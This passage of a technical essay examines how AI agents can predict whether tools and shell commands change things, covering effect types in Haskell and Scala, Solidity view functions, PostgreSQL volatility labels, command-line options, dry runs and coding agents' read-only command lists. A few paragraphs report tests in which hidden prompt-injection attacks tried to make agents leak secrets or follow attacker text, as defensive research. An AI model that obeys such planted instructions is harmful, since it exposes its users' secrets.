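Listing and deleting have the same type in both languages because each sends a request over the network. An agent that assumed that every `IO` function makes a change would therefore raise a false alarm for every remote read.

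Developers can define narrower types. GHC's *Safe Haskell*, part of the manual for Haskell's main compiler, gives the example of an application that accepts plugins from strangers but requires each one to have the type `RIO ()`. The only outside operations this type allows are reading and writing files whose names pass a check. A calendar developer could similarly define a type `CalendarRead` whose only operation lists events. The compiler would then reject any program of that type that tried to delete an event, provided the developer had chosen the type's operations correctly.

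### Escape hatches

Haskell also has a function that removes the `IO` mark:

```haskell
unsafePerformIO :: IO a -> a
```

Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` takes an IO action and returns its result as if the computation were pure. In a talk on Haskell's safety features, Terei (2011) gave the example of a function with type `a -> a`, meaning that it accepts a value of any type and returns one of the same type. A reader would expect the function only to return its argument, but it first uses `unsafePerformIO` to send off a credit card.

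Code written in another language can also have side effects that its declared type doesn't show. A Haskell programmer who imports a C function declares its type, and the compiler can't check the C code to see whether a function declared pure really is.

These features have legitimate uses, such as caching. Unlike a GET endpoint that deletes data, they also leave a visible trace. An agent with the source code can search for `unsafePerformIO`, but it would have to search every library the program uses too.

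Safe Haskell automates much of that search by giving each module, or file of code, one of three labels:

- `Safe`: the compiler bans `unsafePerformIO`, requires an `IO` type for all imported foreign functions, and allows the module to import only trusted modules.
- `Trustworthy`: the module may use unsafe features, and its author vouches that nobody can misuse its public functions.
- `Unsafe`: safe modules can't import it.

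By default, GHC trusts any module whose author has marked it `Trustworthy`. A stricter setting requires whoever compiles the program to list the packages they trust. This setting is off by default because it would make builds fail on some machines and not others, even for people who don't care about Safe Haskell. A host that runs untrusted code should turn it on, since otherwise a malicious author could get a harmful module trusted by marking it `Trustworthy`.

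ezyang (2012) considered the stricter arrangement reasonable for hardened systems, whose administrators can inspect each package, but too much work for programmers who only want to enforce good style. Asking package maintainers to add the label shifts the work to people who may not want to do it.

Safe Haskell also does not protect the machine during compilation. A module can request a custom preprocessor, which runs before the compiler reads the code and can start any process. An agent that builds a stranger's package can therefore cause side effects, even if every function in the package is pure.

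### Where the type ends

Even without escape hatches, the compiler checks only the code it compiles. Suppose the calendar's developer has written `CalendarRead` correctly, so that its one operation sends `GET /events`. The compiler guarantees that a program of this type sends no other kind of request. But if the server deletes old events whenever it receives that request, running the program will delete them.

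A typed client therefore removes only some of the agent's uncertainty. The type determines which requests the program can send, but the agent still has to rely on HTTP's conventions or the service's documentation to predict what the server will do with them.

### Checks while the program runs

Smart contracts are an exception, because the caller and the program it calls both run on the machine that does the enforcing. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and it can call contracts written by strangers. According to the documentation for Solidity, a language for writing smart contracts, a programmer can declare a function `view` to promise that it won't modify the state, or `pure` to promise that it won't read it either. The compiler checks for statements that break the promise, such as storing a value, sending money or calling a function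 that is neither.

The compiler can't check a stranger's contract when it compiles only the caller. Suppose contract A asks contract B for a price, and A's code declares B's `price` function as `view`. The contract at B's address may contain entirely different code that changes a stored record. Buterin and Reitwiessner (2017), in *EIP-214*, proposed an instruction called STATICCALL for such cases, and it works like this:

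1. A calls `price` with STATICCALL, which sets a flag on the call.
2. B's code tries to store a value. Because the flag is set, the virtual machine (the software that runs all contracts) raises an exception instead.
3. The call fails, and B's record stays as it was.

If B calls a third contract, the machine copies the flag to that call, so B can't make the change through that contract either. Solidity began using STATICCALL for `view` functions in version 0.5.0. In earlier versions, programmers could use invalid type conversions to get around the compiler's check and modify state from a `view` function.

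The rule is stricter than HTTP's, which allows a server to log a GET request. A `view` function may not emit an event, Ethereum's form of log entry, so a developer who wants a record of every read cannot declare the function `view`.

The protection has gaps. Solidity uses a different instruction to call functions in shared libraries, so only the compiler checks a library's `view` functions. The machine also can't stop a function from reading state, so it enforces `view` but only the part of `pure` that bans changing state. And an agent outside the blockchain doesn't set the flag when it sends an ordinary transaction to a `view` function. The agent can avoid this risk by asking one of the network's computers to run the function and discard any changes, which is the normal way to call such functions from outside.

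The database PostgreSQL has weaker labels. PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* defines three for functions stored in a database:

- `VOLATILE`, the default, allows anything, including changes to the data.
- `STABLE` means that the function doesn't modify the database and gives the same results for the same arguments within one statement.
- `IMMUTABLE` means that it doesn't modify the database and gives the same results forever.

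The PostgreSQL 18.3 documentation page *CREATE FUNCTION* still lists all three. They are mainly promises that the database's optimizer relies on when it looks for faster ways to run a query. If an author labels a function `STABLE`, the optimizer may replace many calls with one. A hidden side effect might then happen once instead of a thousand times, much as a GET request meant to unsubscribe someone may never reach the server if a web cache answers it.

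PostgreSQL enforces its volatility labels only in part. It allows no SQL command except SELECT in functions labelled `STABLE` or `IMMUTABLE`. But in an example from AWS's database blog, it accepts an `IMMUTABLE` function that creates a table and reports the error only when the function runs. So a function can carry one of these labels without having passed the check.

PostgreSQL's documentation calls the rule "not a completely bulletproof test", because a SELECT can call other functions. Suppose `events_on(day)` is labelled `STABLE` and contains a single SELECT, which calls a `VOLATILE` function, `mark_seen`. The server lets `events_on` run because it contains only a SELECT, and `mark_seen` updates the invitations. Solidity's compiler would reject the equivalent code, because a `view` function may not call an unlabelled one.

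`VOLATILE` isn't evidence that a function changes anything either. A function that returns random numbers has to use it, and it is also the default. As in MCP, a forgotten label can therefore cause only a false alarm.

| Declaration | What a machine checks | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pure type in ordinary Haskell | The compiler checks the code before it runs | The code uses `unsafePerformIO` or foreign code |
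| Pure type in a `Safe` module | The compiler also bans the escape hatches | A `Trustworthy` module breaks its author's promise |
| `view` in Solidity | The compiler checks the code, and the virtual machine blocks changes during static calls | A library function has only the compiler's check |
| `STABLE` in PostgreSQL | The server blocks SQL commands other than SELECT | The function calls a `VOLATILE` function |

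### Typed languages for code that agents write

Agents increasingly write short programs that combine several tool calls, and a host can compile such a program before running it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, an MCP server that does this for programs written in Scala 3, a language Odersky created.

TACIT controls effects through capabilities. A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to do something, such as a `FileSystem` value that gives access to one folder. An experimental part of Scala's compiler, the capture checker, records in each function's type which capabilities the function holds:

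```scala
String ->{f} Unit    // may use the file f
String -> Unit       // holds no capability, so it is pure
```

If every outside effect requires a capability, a function that holds no capabilities can't have outside effects. TACIT uses this to protect secrets. It wraps confidential text in a container called `Classified`, and an agent can process the contents only by passing the container a pure function. The function can count the words, for example, but one that copies the text into the file `f` has `{f}` in its type, so the compiler rejects the program. The word count stays wrapped, and if the agent prints it, the agent sees only asterisks while the user sees the number.

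Agents must write in a "safe mode" that bans features that could stop the compiler from tracking a capability. As in Haskell, library authors can vouch for code the compiler can't verify, such as a cache.

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave two models a project folder that contained secret keys and documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 hidden attacks, and added 11 tasks in which the user openly or deceptively asked for secrets.

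| Runs in which a secret leaked | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attacks, secrets not wrapped | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| Requests for secrets, not wrapped | 2 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Both kinds, secrets wrapped | 0 of 131 | 0 of 131 |

Most of the measured difference comes from 11 tasks, so the figures alone are modest evidence. The better reason for confidence is that a program that leaks a secret shouldn't compile, whichever model wrote it. This assumes that the compiler, the library and the trusted model that summarises secret documents all work correctly. Researchers have proved the basic capture-checking rules sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own argument.

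The test measured disclosure, which is only part of what an agent's user cares about. TACIT's handle for a file offers `read`, `write` and `delete` together, so a type showing that a function uses the folder doesn't show whether it will read the files or delete them. Among the signatures that Odersky and colleagues print for an airline task are these:

```scala
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
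def searchDirectFlight(origin: String, destination: String,
                       date: String): List[DirectFlight]
```

An agent can tell from the names that one cancels a booking and the other only searches, but their types don't show the difference. In principle, a library author could give reading and writing separate capabilities. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends Scala's checker to let types include or exclude whole kinds of capability instead of naming each one, which might help. Lean 4, a program for verifying proofs, has checked the proof that the extended rules are sound.

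TACIT's guarantee also excludes external commands. If the user allows an agent to run another program, the compiler can't check what that program does, so the researchers recommend using a sandbox as well.

Writing typed code didn't make agents much worse at their work. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls, and at most 7.9 percent of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent without.

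TACIT compares less favourably with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' success rates comparable on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with hidden attacks. But with the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas, including 53 percent of office tasks against CaMeL's 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed far more travel tasks, 64 percent against 1.4 percent, and slightly more banking tasks.

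Zhou and colleagues took a similar approach with a Haskell system called ELBA, in which the surrounding application fixes the type of any program the agent writes. If an agent starts a second agent, the second is bound by the same type or a stricter one. All the models they tried resisted AgentDojo's attacks without help, so they simulated a worse case by making any agent that read an attacker's text follow it. Each of four models then had 735 runs:

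| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted | 58 to 84% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 67 to 76% | 40 to 48% |

The policy blocked every attack, but it also blocked much legitimate work. Types did only part of the blocking. They forced each program to use a library that labels data by its source, and that library blocked forbidden transfers while the program ran. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such a policy to decide which calls need a person's approval. The user could then approve some of the legitimate tasks that the policy would otherwise block.

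*ETAS* (2026) might suit approvals better. In Koka, a function that handles an exception no longer shows it in its type. ETAS keeps every requested effect in a summary, even if other code has handled the request. It also lets developers set rules about the order of effects, such as requiring human approval before any deletion. The compiler checks what it can in advance, and a monitor checks the rest while the program runs. The system enforced its rules with no mismatches, though only on the project's own test programs.

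Other projects have got less far with effects. The effect system planned for *λ_A* (2026), a formal language for combining agents, would give every tool the effect `io`, so `list_events` and `delete_event` would look the same. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a language with a model inside its compiler, effects are "a thin layer" that shows which effects occur and in what order. Its designers hope to add rules, such as one that forbids network traffic after the program has read a password.

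### How little software has such types

Odersky and colleagues describe Scala 3 as the only production-ready language whose types track capabilities, though developers have to turn on an experimental feature to use them. The checks slow compilation only slightly. *What's in the Box* (2025) found that capture checking took less than 15 percent of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library. The larger burden is rewriting code that already works. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools needs typed signatures, which took a few hundred lines for the airline or the shop.

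Most of the tools that an agent finds were written without effect types. The 19,200 tools that Shi and colleagues collected are in Python, whose standard type annotations don't cover side effects. MCP has no field for effect types, so even a server written in Haskell can't pass them to the agent. Its author could set `readOnlyHint` to `true` for a function with a pure type, but the host would receive the same unverified value that any other author could send. Few tools would have a pure type anyway, since a lookup over a network isn't pure.

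So only people who compile the code themselves can use the guarantee. A host can require the programs its agent writes to have a restricted type, then let some of them run without asking the user.

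## Command-line options: dry run, force and the meaning of a letter

Coding agents run commands that other people wrote, and those commands rarely come with an effect type or a machine-readable hint. An agent therefore has to work out what a command will change from the command's parts and the program's manual. In `rm -r notes`, the program `rm` removes files, the option `-r` makes it remove a directory and everything in it, and the operand `notes` is the directory to remove.

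### What the standards fix

The Open Group (2013), which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems, gives 14 guidelines for the form of a command. An option should be a single letter or digit after a hyphen, options should come before operands, and a double hyphen should mark the end of the options. `rm -- -r` therefore removes a file named `-r`. The guidelines reserve one letter, `-W`, for vendors' options. They don't give any other letter a meaning, and none of them deals with effects.

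Developers of new programs can ignore even these rules, which The Open Group recommends as a way to avoid "the chaos of historical UNIX system command syntax". It reports that when the standard's developers wanted to extend `cc`, the command that compiles C programs, vendors had already used the whole alphabet for its options, so the developers had to create a new command, `c89`.

GNU, the project behind many of the basic commands on Linux, also gives options long names, such as `--force` for `-f`. According to *Command-Line Options*, a section of *The Art of Unix Programming*, long names appeared when some GNU programs began to run out of letters. GNU's *Standards for Command Line Interfaces* encourages developers to spell common options the same way in every program. The only options it recommends for every program are `--help` and `--version`, so an agent can't count on finding `--dry-run`.

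GNU recommends that files named as plain operands should usually be inputs, and that users should name any output file with an option, preferably `-o` or `--output`. This comes close to declaring effects, because if every program worked this way, an agent could tell which files running the command might overwrite. But `cp draft.txt final.txt`, the ordinary way to copy a file, names the output as an operand.

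GNU also lets users put options after operands, which POSIX does not, so the same command can have different effects on two systems. Under the POSIX rules, `rm notes -r` tries to remove two files, `notes` and `-r`, and fails on `notes` if it is a directory. GNU's `rm` treats `-r` as an option and deletes the directory with its contents.

### One letter in different programs

Most of the entries below appear in GNU's *Table of Long Options*. The others are in the manuals of the programs concerned.

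| Letter | Holds back a change | Affects only what the user sees | Causes a change or removes a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-n` | `make`, `rsync`, `git push`: dry run | `cat`: numbers the lines; `ls`: shows users and groups as numbers | `git commit`: skips checks |
| `-i` | `cp`, `mv`, `rm`: asks first | `diff`: ignores upper and lower case; `ls`: shows each file's index number | `sed`: overwrites the file; `cpio`: extracts files from an archive |
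| `-f` | None of these programs | `tail`: keeps showing new lines | `cp`, `mv`, `rm`: force |
| `-r` | None of these programs | `ls`, `sort`: reverses the order; `uname`: shows the system's release | `rm`: deletes directories; `tar`: adds files to an archive |

A letter can also have a meaning that fits none of these columns. In `tar` and `make`, `-f` specifies the file to use, and in `xargs`, `-n` sets how many items to pass to another command at a time.

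The Linux Documentation Project's *Standard Command-Line Options* lists the usual meanings of options but warns that it is "dangerous to assume" a program follows them. Reference tables can also be wrong. An older copy of GNU's table lists `-n` as the option that makes `sed`, a text editor used in scripts, read its instructions from a file. GNU now lists the correct option, `-f`; `-n` suppresses `sed`'s normal output.

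The letter can even change its meaning within one program. Git, which records the history of a software project, has many subcommands, and `-n` does different things in these four:

- `git push -n` is a dry run. Git's manual describes it as doing everything "except actually send the updates" to the shared copy of the project.
- `git commit -n` records a change without running two of the project's checks, called hooks.
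- `git cherry-pick -n` copies a change from elsewhere in the history into the user's files but doesn't record it.
- `git log -n 5` shows the last five changes.

Suppose a team uses a hook to stop anyone from committing a password. An agent has learned from `git push` that `-n` means a dry run, so as a precaution it runs `git commit -n -m "Update settings"` to see what Git would record. In `git commit`, however, `-n` skips the hook, so Git records the change without checking the settings for a password. The agent can still undo the commit on its own computer, but if it pushes the change, other people may copy any password in it before anyone notices.

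In Git's source code, the dry-run option for `git commit` has only a long name, `--dry-run`. An agent should therefore prefer long names. They are easier for a person to check, and a program that lacks the option is more likely to reject a long name than to interpret it as a different option. Users can shorten a long name as long as only one option matches, according to the GNU C Library's *Argument Syntax*, but it is better to write it in full because a later version may add a second match.

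### What "force" removes

`--force` tells a program to skip a check or overcome an obstacle, and the check differs from program to program. For `rm`, the effects of `-r` and `-f` depend on what is at the path:

| Command | `path` is a file | `path` is a directory | Nothing is at `path` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm path` | Deletes it | Error, no change | Error |
| `rm -r path` | Deletes it | Deletes it and its contents | Error |
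| `rm -f path` | Deletes it | Error, no change | Reports success |
| `rm -rf path` | Deletes it | Deletes it and its contents | Reports success |

The `-r` option lets `rm` delete a whole directory. Adding `-f` turns off the prompts for write-protected files and the error messages for missing ones. This makes retries simpler, since a second attempt also succeeds, but it hides typing errors. If an agent misspells the path, `rm -f` reports success and leaves the intended file in place.

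The option can do much more damage in other programs. `git push --force` can replace a project's shared history and drop colleagues' changes, whereas `cp -f` only removes a destination file that it can't open and then tries again.

An agent also can't assume a command is harmless just because it lacks `--force`, since programs differ in what they do by default. `cp` normally overwrites an existing file without asking, so `cp draft.txt final.txt` can destroy the final version. By default, `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking, requires the user to add `-f` or choose the interactive mode before it deletes anything.

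### Programs that mostly read

`find`, `sed` and `sort` are usually harmless. `find` lists the files that match a description, `sed` prints an edited copy of a text, and `sort` prints lines in order. But each has documented options that delete or write:

| Usual command | What it does | With another option | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find . -name "*.tmp"` | Lists temporary files | `find . -name "*.tmp" -delete` | Deletes those files |
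| `sed "s/Mon/Tue/" plan.txt` | Prints the text with the day changed | `sed -i "s/Mon/Tue/" plan.txt` | Overwrites `plan.txt` |
| `sort names.txt` | Prints the names in order | `sort -o names.txt names.txt` | Overwrites `names.txt` |

`find` is also unusual because it works through its conditions and actions from left to right, so their order matters. The command in the table checks each name first and deletes only the files that match. If an agent writes `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`, `find` tries to delete each file before checking its name, and so tries to delete everything in the current directory. The manual warns about this. The POSIX guideline that the order of options shouldn't matter doesn't apply, because these conditions and actions aren't options in the POSIX sense, even though they begin with a hyphen.

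Some programs can't be classified on their own because their effects depend on their arguments. `xargs` runs whatever command it receives, so `xargs wc` counts words and `xargs rm` deletes files. `curl` sends web requests, often to download files, but `curl -X DELETE` sends an HTTP DELETE request, so the agent has to judge the HTTP method and address.

Even so, most real commands are simple. In *Caruca*, a paper on a tool for describing commands, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) counted the options in about 665,000 commands from more than 49,000 shell scripts on GitHub. They found that 64.7 percent had no option, 29.0 percent had one and 5.9 percent had two. The ten most common programs accounted for about 86 percent of the commands. A host could therefore cover most routine work by describing a few programs and their common options, if agents use commands roughly as these scripts do.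 That is uncertain, because the sample comes only from projects written mainly in shell.

### Attempts to classify Unix commands

*PaSh* (Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that speeds up shell scripts by splitting their work among several processors. This is safe only if a command's result depends on its input and nothing else, so the researchers had to find out which commands affect the rest of the system. They studied the POSIX commands and sorted them into four classes.

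| Class | How the command works | Examples | POSIX commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Handles each line separately | `cat`, `grep`, `tr` | 19 (12.7%) |
| Parallelizable pure | Combines results from many lines, and processors can share the work | `sort`, `wc`, `head` | 13 (8.7%) |
| Non-parallelizable pure | Needs each result before it can calculate the next | `sha1sum` | 11 (7.3%) |
| Side-effectful | Interacts with the rest of the system | `cp`, `env`, `whoami` | 105 (70.4%) |

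Among GNU Coreutils, the basic file and text commands on Linux, 61 commands (58.6 percent) were classed as side-effectful. That class includes commands that change nothing, such as `whoami`, which prints the user's name, and `date` when it only prints the time. Both are included because they take information from the system instead of from an input file. The figures therefore don't show that most Unix commands change something, and a host that asked for approval before every command in the class would raise many false alarms.

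An option can also change a command's class. `cat` is stateless, but `cat -n` has to keep a count of lines. Vasilakis and colleagues therefore described each command by its default class and the options that change it. They described 47 commands in three or four hours, and PaSh puts any command without a description in the most restrictive class.

Writing these descriptions by hand doesn't scale to every program and version, and people make mistakes. Lamprou and colleagues, who include two of PaSh's creators, built Caruca to produce them automatically:

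1. A language model turns the command's manual into a structured list of its options and the type of value each one takes.
2. Caruca generates commands from the list, with up to four options each, and pairs them with different situations, such as a path that leads to a file, a directory or nothing. For `rm`, this gives more than 8.7 million combinations.
3. It runs each combination in a sandbox that writes any changes to a separate layer, so the real files stay as they were.
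4. It records how the command uses files, compares the files before and after, and writes down what the command requires and what it changes.

Caruca uses the language model only to read the manual. It bases its statements about effects on what the commands did, so those statements are better evidence than a summary of the documentation.

Caruca correctly described 59 of the 60 commands that had handwritten descriptions to compare with. The exception was `git`, which needs an existing project, and Caruca's test directories didn't contain one. This gap is important because coding agents use `git` constantly. For PaSh, the researchers compared only the command forms that PaSh's own tests use, because the handwritten labels for some other forms were wrong.

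Their corrections show why these labels are a poor guide for an agent. They moved `ps`, which lists running programs, from stateless to side-effectful, and `cp` from side-effectful to pure. Both moves make sense for splitting up work, because the output of `ps` depends on what the system is doing at that moment, while `cp` writes only to a path the user names, so another program can determine in advance which file will change. But `ps` is read-only, and `cp` can overwrite a file. If a host ran every "pure" command without asking, it would make a false-safe error with `cp`.

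Caruca's description is more useful than the class label. For `rm -rf`, it specifies that the path may lead to a file, a directory or nothing, and that nothing will be there afterwards. An agent could check a planned command against such a description.

Lamprou and colleagues calculate that Caruca's tests cover 97.8 percent of the commands in their GitHub sample, but only about 10 percent exactly matched a command it had run. The rest of the coverage depends on assumptions, for instance that changing a file name or a piece of text makes no difference. They acknowledge that the assumption about text is wrong for programs such as `xargs`. Caruca also ignores environment variables, the settings that a program inherits from its surroundings. It records mainly file activity, so a command that read a file and uploaded it might appear only to have read it.

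### What a dry run promises

You can learn a command's effects in advance by running it in a sandbox or, if the program supports it, by doing a dry run. ChromiumOS's *cli guidelines* tell its developers that a tool run with `--dry-run` should show what it would have done, and that users should be able to repeat the dry run as often as they like. The dry run may contact network services or do heavy computation as long as it changes nothing. It may also skip prompts, so the real run may stop for input even if the dry run didn't.

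An agent that relies on a dry run assumes that the program has the option, that the option prevents every change, and that nothing important will change before the real run.

The option may be missing. According to *The Single UNIX ® Specification, Version 2*, a standard utility normally responds to an option it doesn't recognise with an error message and a failure code. Trying `--dry-run` on such a program costs little. Other programs don't have to check. Suppose a developer has written a script called `publish.sh` to copy a finished website to the server:

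```
#!/bin/sh
cp -r build/. /srv/site/
```

The script ignores its arguments, so both `./publish.sh --dry-run` and `./publish.sh --help` publish the site. The agent should read a short script like this one before running it. For a larger program, it should check that the documentation lists the option before using it.

The dry run may also be incomplete. `make` is a program that builds software by following instructions in a makefile, and `make -n` is one of the oldest dry runs. It prints the commands that `make` would run. Consider these instructions for cleaning up:

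```
clean:
	rm -f report.txt
	+rm -f cache.txt
```

If an agent runs `make -n clean`, `make` prints both commands but also runs the second, which deletes `cache.txt`, because the plus sign marks a line that `make` must run even in a dry run. This feature exists because a large project's makefile often calls `make` again for each part, and those inner calls have to run to print their commands. `make` also runs any line that contains `$(MAKE)` during a dry run, and it may rebuild makefiles that the main one includes.

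The output of `make -n` can also be uninformative. If the instructions contain the line `./deploy`, the dry run prints `./deploy`, so the agent learns which program would run but nothing about its effects.

Even a complete dry run describes only the moment at which it ran. `rsync`, for example, copies files between directories or computers, and with `--delete` it removes files from the destination that no longer exist at the source. An agent wants to update a backup of the user's photos:

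1. It runs `rsync -anv --delete photos/ backup/`, in which `-n` makes this a dry run and `-v` makes `rsync` list the changes. The output lists two new photos to copy and nothing to delete.
2. A colleague moves the contents of `photos` to another disk.
3. The agent runs `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/`. The source is now empty, so `rsync` deletes the whole backup.

The dry run was accurate. Keeping the delay between the dry run and the real run short makes such an accident less likely, but only a check during the real run can prevent it. In this case the agent could use `--max-delete`, which stops `rsync` from deleting more than a given number of files.

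### How four tools preview changes

These tools cover different parts of the problem:

| Preview | What it does | What it can miss | What happens if things change before the real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rsync --dry-run` | Compares source and destination, and lists the differences if the user adds `-v` or `-i` | Failures while writing, such as a full disk | `rsync` compares again and may do something else |
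| `kubectl --dry-run=client` | Prints the object it would send | The server's checks and additions | The server acts on the new situation |
| `kubectl --dry-run=server` | Sends the request, which the server processes but doesn't save | Whatever happens after a saved change | The server acts on the new situation |
| `terraform plan` | Compares a description of the desired system with the existing one | Errors and values that appear only during the change | Terraform can refuse an outdated saved plan |
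| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | Runs the command but skips the changes its author has guarded | Any change the author forgot to guard | The command acts on the new situation |

`rsync` has an unusually clear standard for the accuracy of its dry run. According to its manual, the itemised list of changes should be the same in a dry run and a real run that follows it, except in cases of deliberate trickery or system failure, and any other difference is a bug.

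`kubectl` controls Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. Its client-side dry run can check the form of a request, but the server might still refuse the request or fill in settings that the agent hasn't seen. A server-side dry run reveals both, but it can't show everything that follows from a change. If an agent asks Kubernetes to run three copies of a program, the server-side dry run returns the request as the server would store it but starts no copies, so the agent won't find out whether the program crashes.

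The server mode also depends on another declaration. An administrator can have Kubernetes pass requests to admission webhooks, which are outside programs that check or alter the requests. A webhook might write to its own database even in a dry run, so Kubernetes requires each webhook's configuration to state that the webhook has no side effects, or none during a dry run. Kubernetes does not verify this statement. If it is false, a command that the agent ran as a preview changes something outside Kubernetes.

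Terraform creates and alters cloud services to match a written description. Its plan, which shows the changes before Terraform makes them, can reveal effects that are hard to guess from the description. For example, changing one database setting may look like a small edit, but if the cloud provider doesn't allow that change on an existing database, Terraform has to destroy the database and create a new one.

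Terraform is also the only one of these tools that can tie the preview to the real run. An agent can save a plan to a file, show it to the user and then apply that file. If Terraform's record of the system has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan, much as a server rejects an HTTP request with an outdated `If-Match` header. But if a colleague changes a service by hand on the provider's website, the record stays the same, so Terraform may still accept the plan.

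PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has both a preview option and naming rules for commands. Command names have the form verb-noun, such as `Get-Item` or `Remove-Item`, and Microsoft publishes a list of approved verbs with definitions. `Get` means retrieve, `New` means create, and `Remove` means delete from a container. This makes names more informative than in most programming languages, where each author decides what `get` means. PowerShell warns users when they load a module with unapproved verbs, but it checks only the word, so a function called `Get-Event` can still delete events.

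The list of approved verbs defines `Sync` as making sure that two or more resources are in the same state. That definition would fit the calendar service's `sync` operation exactly, but it doesn't specify which copy of the calendar would overwrite the other.

`-WhatIf` is PowerShell's dry run. An author who wants to support it declares this at the top of the function and then guards each change:

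```
function Remove-CalendarEvent {
    [CmdletBinding(SupportsShouldProcess)]
    param($Id)
    if ($PSCmdlet.ShouldProcess($Id, "Delete event")) {
        Invoke-RestMethod -Method Delete -Uri "$Server/events/$Id"
    }
}
```

If an agent runs `Remove-CalendarEvent 7 -WhatIf`, `ShouldProcess` prints that the command would delete event 7 and returns false, so the function doesn't send the request. If the author keeps the declaration but forgets the `if`, PowerShell still accepts `-WhatIf`, and the function deletes the event. Microsoft's code checker for PowerShell looks for this mismatch. It also warns about functions whose verbs suggest a change, such as `Remove` or `Set`, if they don't support `-WhatIf`. But authors have to choose to run the checker, and an agent can't tell from the command whether they did.

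### Read-only lists in coding agents

Hosts that let agents run shell commands need a quick way to decide which commands require the user's approval. Several use a list of read-only commands. According to its documentation, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands such as `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and read-only forms of `git` without a prompt. OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose source code is public, has a similar list.

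Program names alone wouldn't be enough for such a list, so both hosts check more than the name. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, treated `find` as read-only unless the command included an option such as `-delete`. They accepted `sed` only in a narrow form that prints chosen lines of a file. They also split a combined command into its parts and required every part to be on the list, so starting with `ls` wasn't enough for `ls && rm notes.txt` to pass.

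These lists are written by the host's developers, whereas MCP's hints come from the tool's author. The developers have studied the options of `find` and judged for themselves whether it is read-only, as PaSh's creators did for their own purpose. A malicious tool author can't change that judgement, but the host's developers have to keep up with every new option. They also have to assume that the name `find` runs the program they studied, not a script of the same name.

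A project's own program for showing test results may be harmless but won't be on the list, so the host may ask the user for approval each time the agent runs it. Users can usually stop these requests by adding the program to the list, but they then become responsible for knowing what its options do. Allowing one exact command, such as `npm test`, is safer than allowing every command that begins with `npm`, a package manager that can also install and publish software. Even so, `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its test, so an agent that edits those files can change what the approved command does.

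Because of such cases, Codex CLI also runs commands in a sandbox that can restrict where they write and whether they can use the network. The list then mainly determines when to interrupt the user, and the sandbox limits the damage if an entry is wrong. Neither protects files that the agent is allowed to edit. A mistaken `sed -i` inside the project directory can still overwrite the user's work, and the user may not be able to recover it without a Git commit or another copy.

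## How much a declaration should change an agent's expectation

An agent that calls `list_events` without asking, because the tool has a read-only hint, is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The hint states a property that matters to the task.
2. The tool's author knew whether the tool has that property and set the hint accordingly.
3. The agent or its host takes the hint to mean what the author meant.
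4. The agent uses the tool in conditions like those that have kept such declarations accurate.

The same argument applies to a GET request, a name that begins with `get`, or a `--dry-run` option, and any one of its premises can be false even if the others are true.

### Where the argument can fail

A true declaration can leave out the risk that matters. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old drafts from a shared folder, and the company has to preserve one of them as evidence for a lawsuit. The deletion tool has the same destructive hint for every draft, so the agent can't use the hint to identify the one it must keep. Similarly, a read-only hint doesn't cover the disclosure of confidential information. A declaration doesn't have to cover every risk, because the host can have separate rules for confidentiality and cost. But many hosts have no such rules, and a host that checks only whether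 a tool writes will miss the other risks.

Developers may also misjudge their own tools. A tool can call a library that changes something its developer never considered, and whether a change is destructive is partly a matter of opinion. Yao and colleagues asked two language models with access to the source code of several hundred tools whether each tool was destructive, and the models agreed on 89 percent of them. Two people then classified a sample of 60 tools. Of the 56 they felt sure about, they disagreed with the models on five, all of which the models had called destructive and the people considered harmless or reversible. "Read-only" is easier to judge than "destructive", and nobody is better placed to judge it than the developer. But developers mostly test whether a tool does what it should, and such tests can miss its other effects.

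The agent can misread an accurate declaration, because a language model may react to a label's wording more than to its meaning. The best remedy is to have ordinary code make the decision. A host can check `readOnlyHint` with an `if` statement, which treats the same value the same way every time. Code can also check HTTP methods, other metadata fields and types, but names and descriptions still need interpretation. The host's developer can also misunderstand a field, for example by assuming that a non-destructive action is always reversible.

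The premise about conditions of use is the hardest to defend. Declarations stay accurate partly because someone notices when they are wrong. If a public website has a GET link that deletes a page, a crawler will probably follow it eventually, giving the owner a reason to fix it. Crawlers seldom get past a login, but agents often work inside a customer's account. Endpoints can also behave differently for logged-in users. For example, when a guest's agent requests `GET /events/7`, the server may record that the guest has read the invitation, which it can't do for an anonymous visitor.

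Logged-in endpoints get some testing when people reload pages, browsers prefetch links, and security researchers look for requests they can forge. A popular service therefore probably has fewer bad GET endpoints than an internal tool with a dozen users. MCP hints have had much less testing, because most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues surveyed ignore them, and nobody reports damage from a wrong hint that no program acts on. If more hosts start to use the hints, users will find more of the errors, but some users will lose data in the process. An agent can avoid being the first to test a declaration on real data by starting with a test account or a read-only credential.

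### Bayes' rule with invented figures

Since none of the premises is certain, a declaration is best treated as evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Let W mean that a tool writes, in the sense of changing something, and R that it has a read-only label. The probability that a tool writes, given the label, is:

```
                         P(R | W) × P(W)
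P(W | R) = -------------------------------------------
           P(R | W) × P(W) + P(R | not W) × P(not W)
```

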